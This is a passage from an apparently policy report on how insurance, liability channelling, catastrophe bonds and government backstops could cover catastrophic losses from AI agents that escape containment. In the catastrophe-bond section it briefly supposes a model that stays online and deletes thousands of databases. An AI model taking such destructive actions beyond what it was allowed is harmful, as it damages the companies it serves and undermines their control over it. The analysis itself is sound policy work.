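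The labs would ultimately pay, although they could pass some of the cost on to customers. If five labs shared losses equally, a lab that caused a $1 billion loss would bear $200 million, and the other four would bear $800 million between them. This would weaken the responsible lab's incentive to contain its agents but give its four competitors a strong reason to inspect its containment. The mutual could strengthen the lab's incentive by charging it more or making it pay the first part of any loss it causes.

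Trout notes in his 2025 article that nearly all the best-known successes of insurers as private regulators involve mutuals. A mutual's members understand each other's business and can put pressure on a careless company. But labs might not want to show competitors their unreleased models. A mutual with five members would also spread risk much less than one with a thousand, and a single attack technique or faulty test supplier could affect several of the five.

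Trout also warns that a mutual insuring every leading lab could save money by keeping the industry's standards low, because courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. Strict liability would remove that incentive, since labs would have to pay even if their practices were standard in the industry.

### Compulsory cover for labs

Trout doubts that labs will buy enough catastrophe cover voluntarily, so he proposes making it compulsory. He argues against requiring many developers and deployers to carry about $100 million of cover each, because insurers would compete for that business without closely studying catastrophic risks, and the largest companies would insure themselves through captive insurers.

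Trout would require a few leading labs to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specified catastrophes. They couldn't use a captive insurer, and the insurer they chose would need a high financial rating and couldn't exclude dangers such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6–10% of the limit for cover of a few hundred million dollars. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $120–200 million a year. However, he expects the ordinary market to fail somewhere past $500 million, well short of the $2 billion. The government could encourage labs to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers share the risk through a joint underwriting association if the labs did not.

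Labs would pay premiums for this cover, and the insurer would pay losses up to the limit. The responsible lab would owe the rest, and victims would bear whatever it could not pay. The cover's effect on containment depends on whether the insurer can tell a careful lab from a careless one. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that it can, and Trout admits that doing so is difficult.

The proposal would have little direct effect on incidents like the one at Hugging Face, where known costs are far below catastrophic levels. It might help indirectly if the insurer inspected the same test environments to prevent a catastrophe. A rule only for labs would not change deployers' permissions or hosts' controls.

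### Channelling and caps

Under channelling, the law makes one party liable for a certain kind of accident and protects the others from victims' lawsuits. The best-known example is American nuclear power. According to Trout and colleagues, private insurers pay about the first $500 million of losses from a reactor accident, the nuclear industry collectively pays roughly the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. On a $20 billion loss, the government would pay about $6.5 billion.

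Applied to AI, channelling would let victims sue the lab without proving whether the model, the permissions or the sandbox had failed. Insurers could also use all their capacity to cover one defendant instead of covering the lab, deployer and host separately. But a nuclear operator has much more control over its reactor than a lab has over a customer's agent. If deployers and hosts could not be sued, they would have less reason to restrict agents.

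Such laws usually let the designated party try to recover money from others. If a lab could recover only from careless deployers and hosts, both would still have a reason to take care. If it could also enforce the broad indemnities in many current contracts, the deployer might end up paying for the lab's mistakes. Channelling therefore fits best in a lab's own tests, where the lab is already the deployer.

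A cap on liability makes the risk easier to insure, but leaves victims or taxpayers to pay for losses above it. Trout thinks a high cap would barely weaken companies' incentives to be careful, because their safety efforts probably stop increasing beyond a certain level of potential damage. That seems plausible for a lab whose whole business is at stake, but a low cap would let labs take large risks while bearing little of the potential loss.

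### Catastrophe bonds

A catastrophe bond transfers a loss to investors. They place money in a trust and receive high interest, but lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. Payment therefore doesn't depend on an insurer that might go bankrupt, but the bond is expensive because the full amount has to be available from the start. Trout and colleagues estimate that such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

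Leung and colleagues say nobody has yet agreed on a suitable trigger for AI. Suppose a $200 million bond pays if a leading model is unavailable for 24 hours. It might pay after an outage that did little damage because most customers had backups, but pay nothing if the model stayed online and deleted thousands of databases. A trigger based on actual losses would avoid this mismatch, but investors would have to wait for claims, and disputes over their cause, to be settled.

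If an insurer bought this protection, deployers' incentives would hardly change. If a lab bought it for its own liabilities, investors would pay for the lab's failures, and the lab would have less reason to prevent them. Investors could offset this by demanding higher interest from labs with poor containment, but they know much less about a lab's tests than the lab does.

### Government backstops

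Some losses may be too large for any private arrangement to cover. In September 2026, researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re concluded that "extreme cyber accumulation" exceeds what the private sector can bear (Hinton, 2026, *Swiss Re*). Swiss Re would benefit if governments took on the largest losses, but its conclusion is consistent with the mathematics of pooling risk.

The United States already has a government backstop for insured terrorism losses. Under the 2025 terms in the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), the government pays only if insured losses across the industry exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its eligible premiums from the year before. The government then pays 80% of the remainder, with a total programme cap of $100 billion.

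An insurer with $500 million of eligible premiums and $600 million of covered losses would bear the first $100 million and 20% of the remaining $500 million of losses, or $200 million in all. The government would pay the other $400 million.

The terrorism programme would not cover most accumulated losses from agents because it pays only when the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism. An accidental model fault would not qualify, even if it damaged a thousand companies. A new backstop could cover accidents, but taxpayers would then bear part of the cost of poor containment. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme has increased moral hazard. They propose that private companies bear the first losses and that the government be allowed to require security measures, disclosure or premiums in return for its support.

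Federal work on a cyber insurance backstop has moved slowly. The Treasury and the government's cyber security agency began an assessment in 2022 and started considering designs in 2024, according to the Federal Insurance Office (2024). In June 2025, RAND concluded that federal support was worth exploring and proposed that the government collect incident data (Livesay, 2025, *RAND proposes federal cyber insurance data repository*).

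The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, argued in May 2026 that the terrorism programme was not designed for cyber risk and called for a separate federal cyber reinsurance programme (FDD, 2026). It was responding to a Treasury request for comments on the terrorism programme. The Federal Insurance Office's June report includes modelled losses from three cyber disasters, none of which involves the failure of an AI model: a ransomware attack on an email provider, another on a widely used operating system, and the mass cancellation of the security certificates that websites rely on.

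The terrorism programme expires at the end of 2027. A House bill, H.R. 7128, would extend it for seven years and largely keep its present structure, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*. The bill would require the Treasury to announce within 30 days of an event that it had begun deciding whether to certify the event as terrorism. That would reduce one source of delay, but the programme would still not cover accidents. There appears to be no federal backstop for ordinary cyber catastrophes or AI accidents.

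Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act. Trout and colleagues think waiting for one is dangerous. After the 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which grounded aircraft and stopped construction projects until the government stepped in. If a government agrees terms before a disaster, it can also require labs, deployers and hosts to contain their agents before it takes on the risk.
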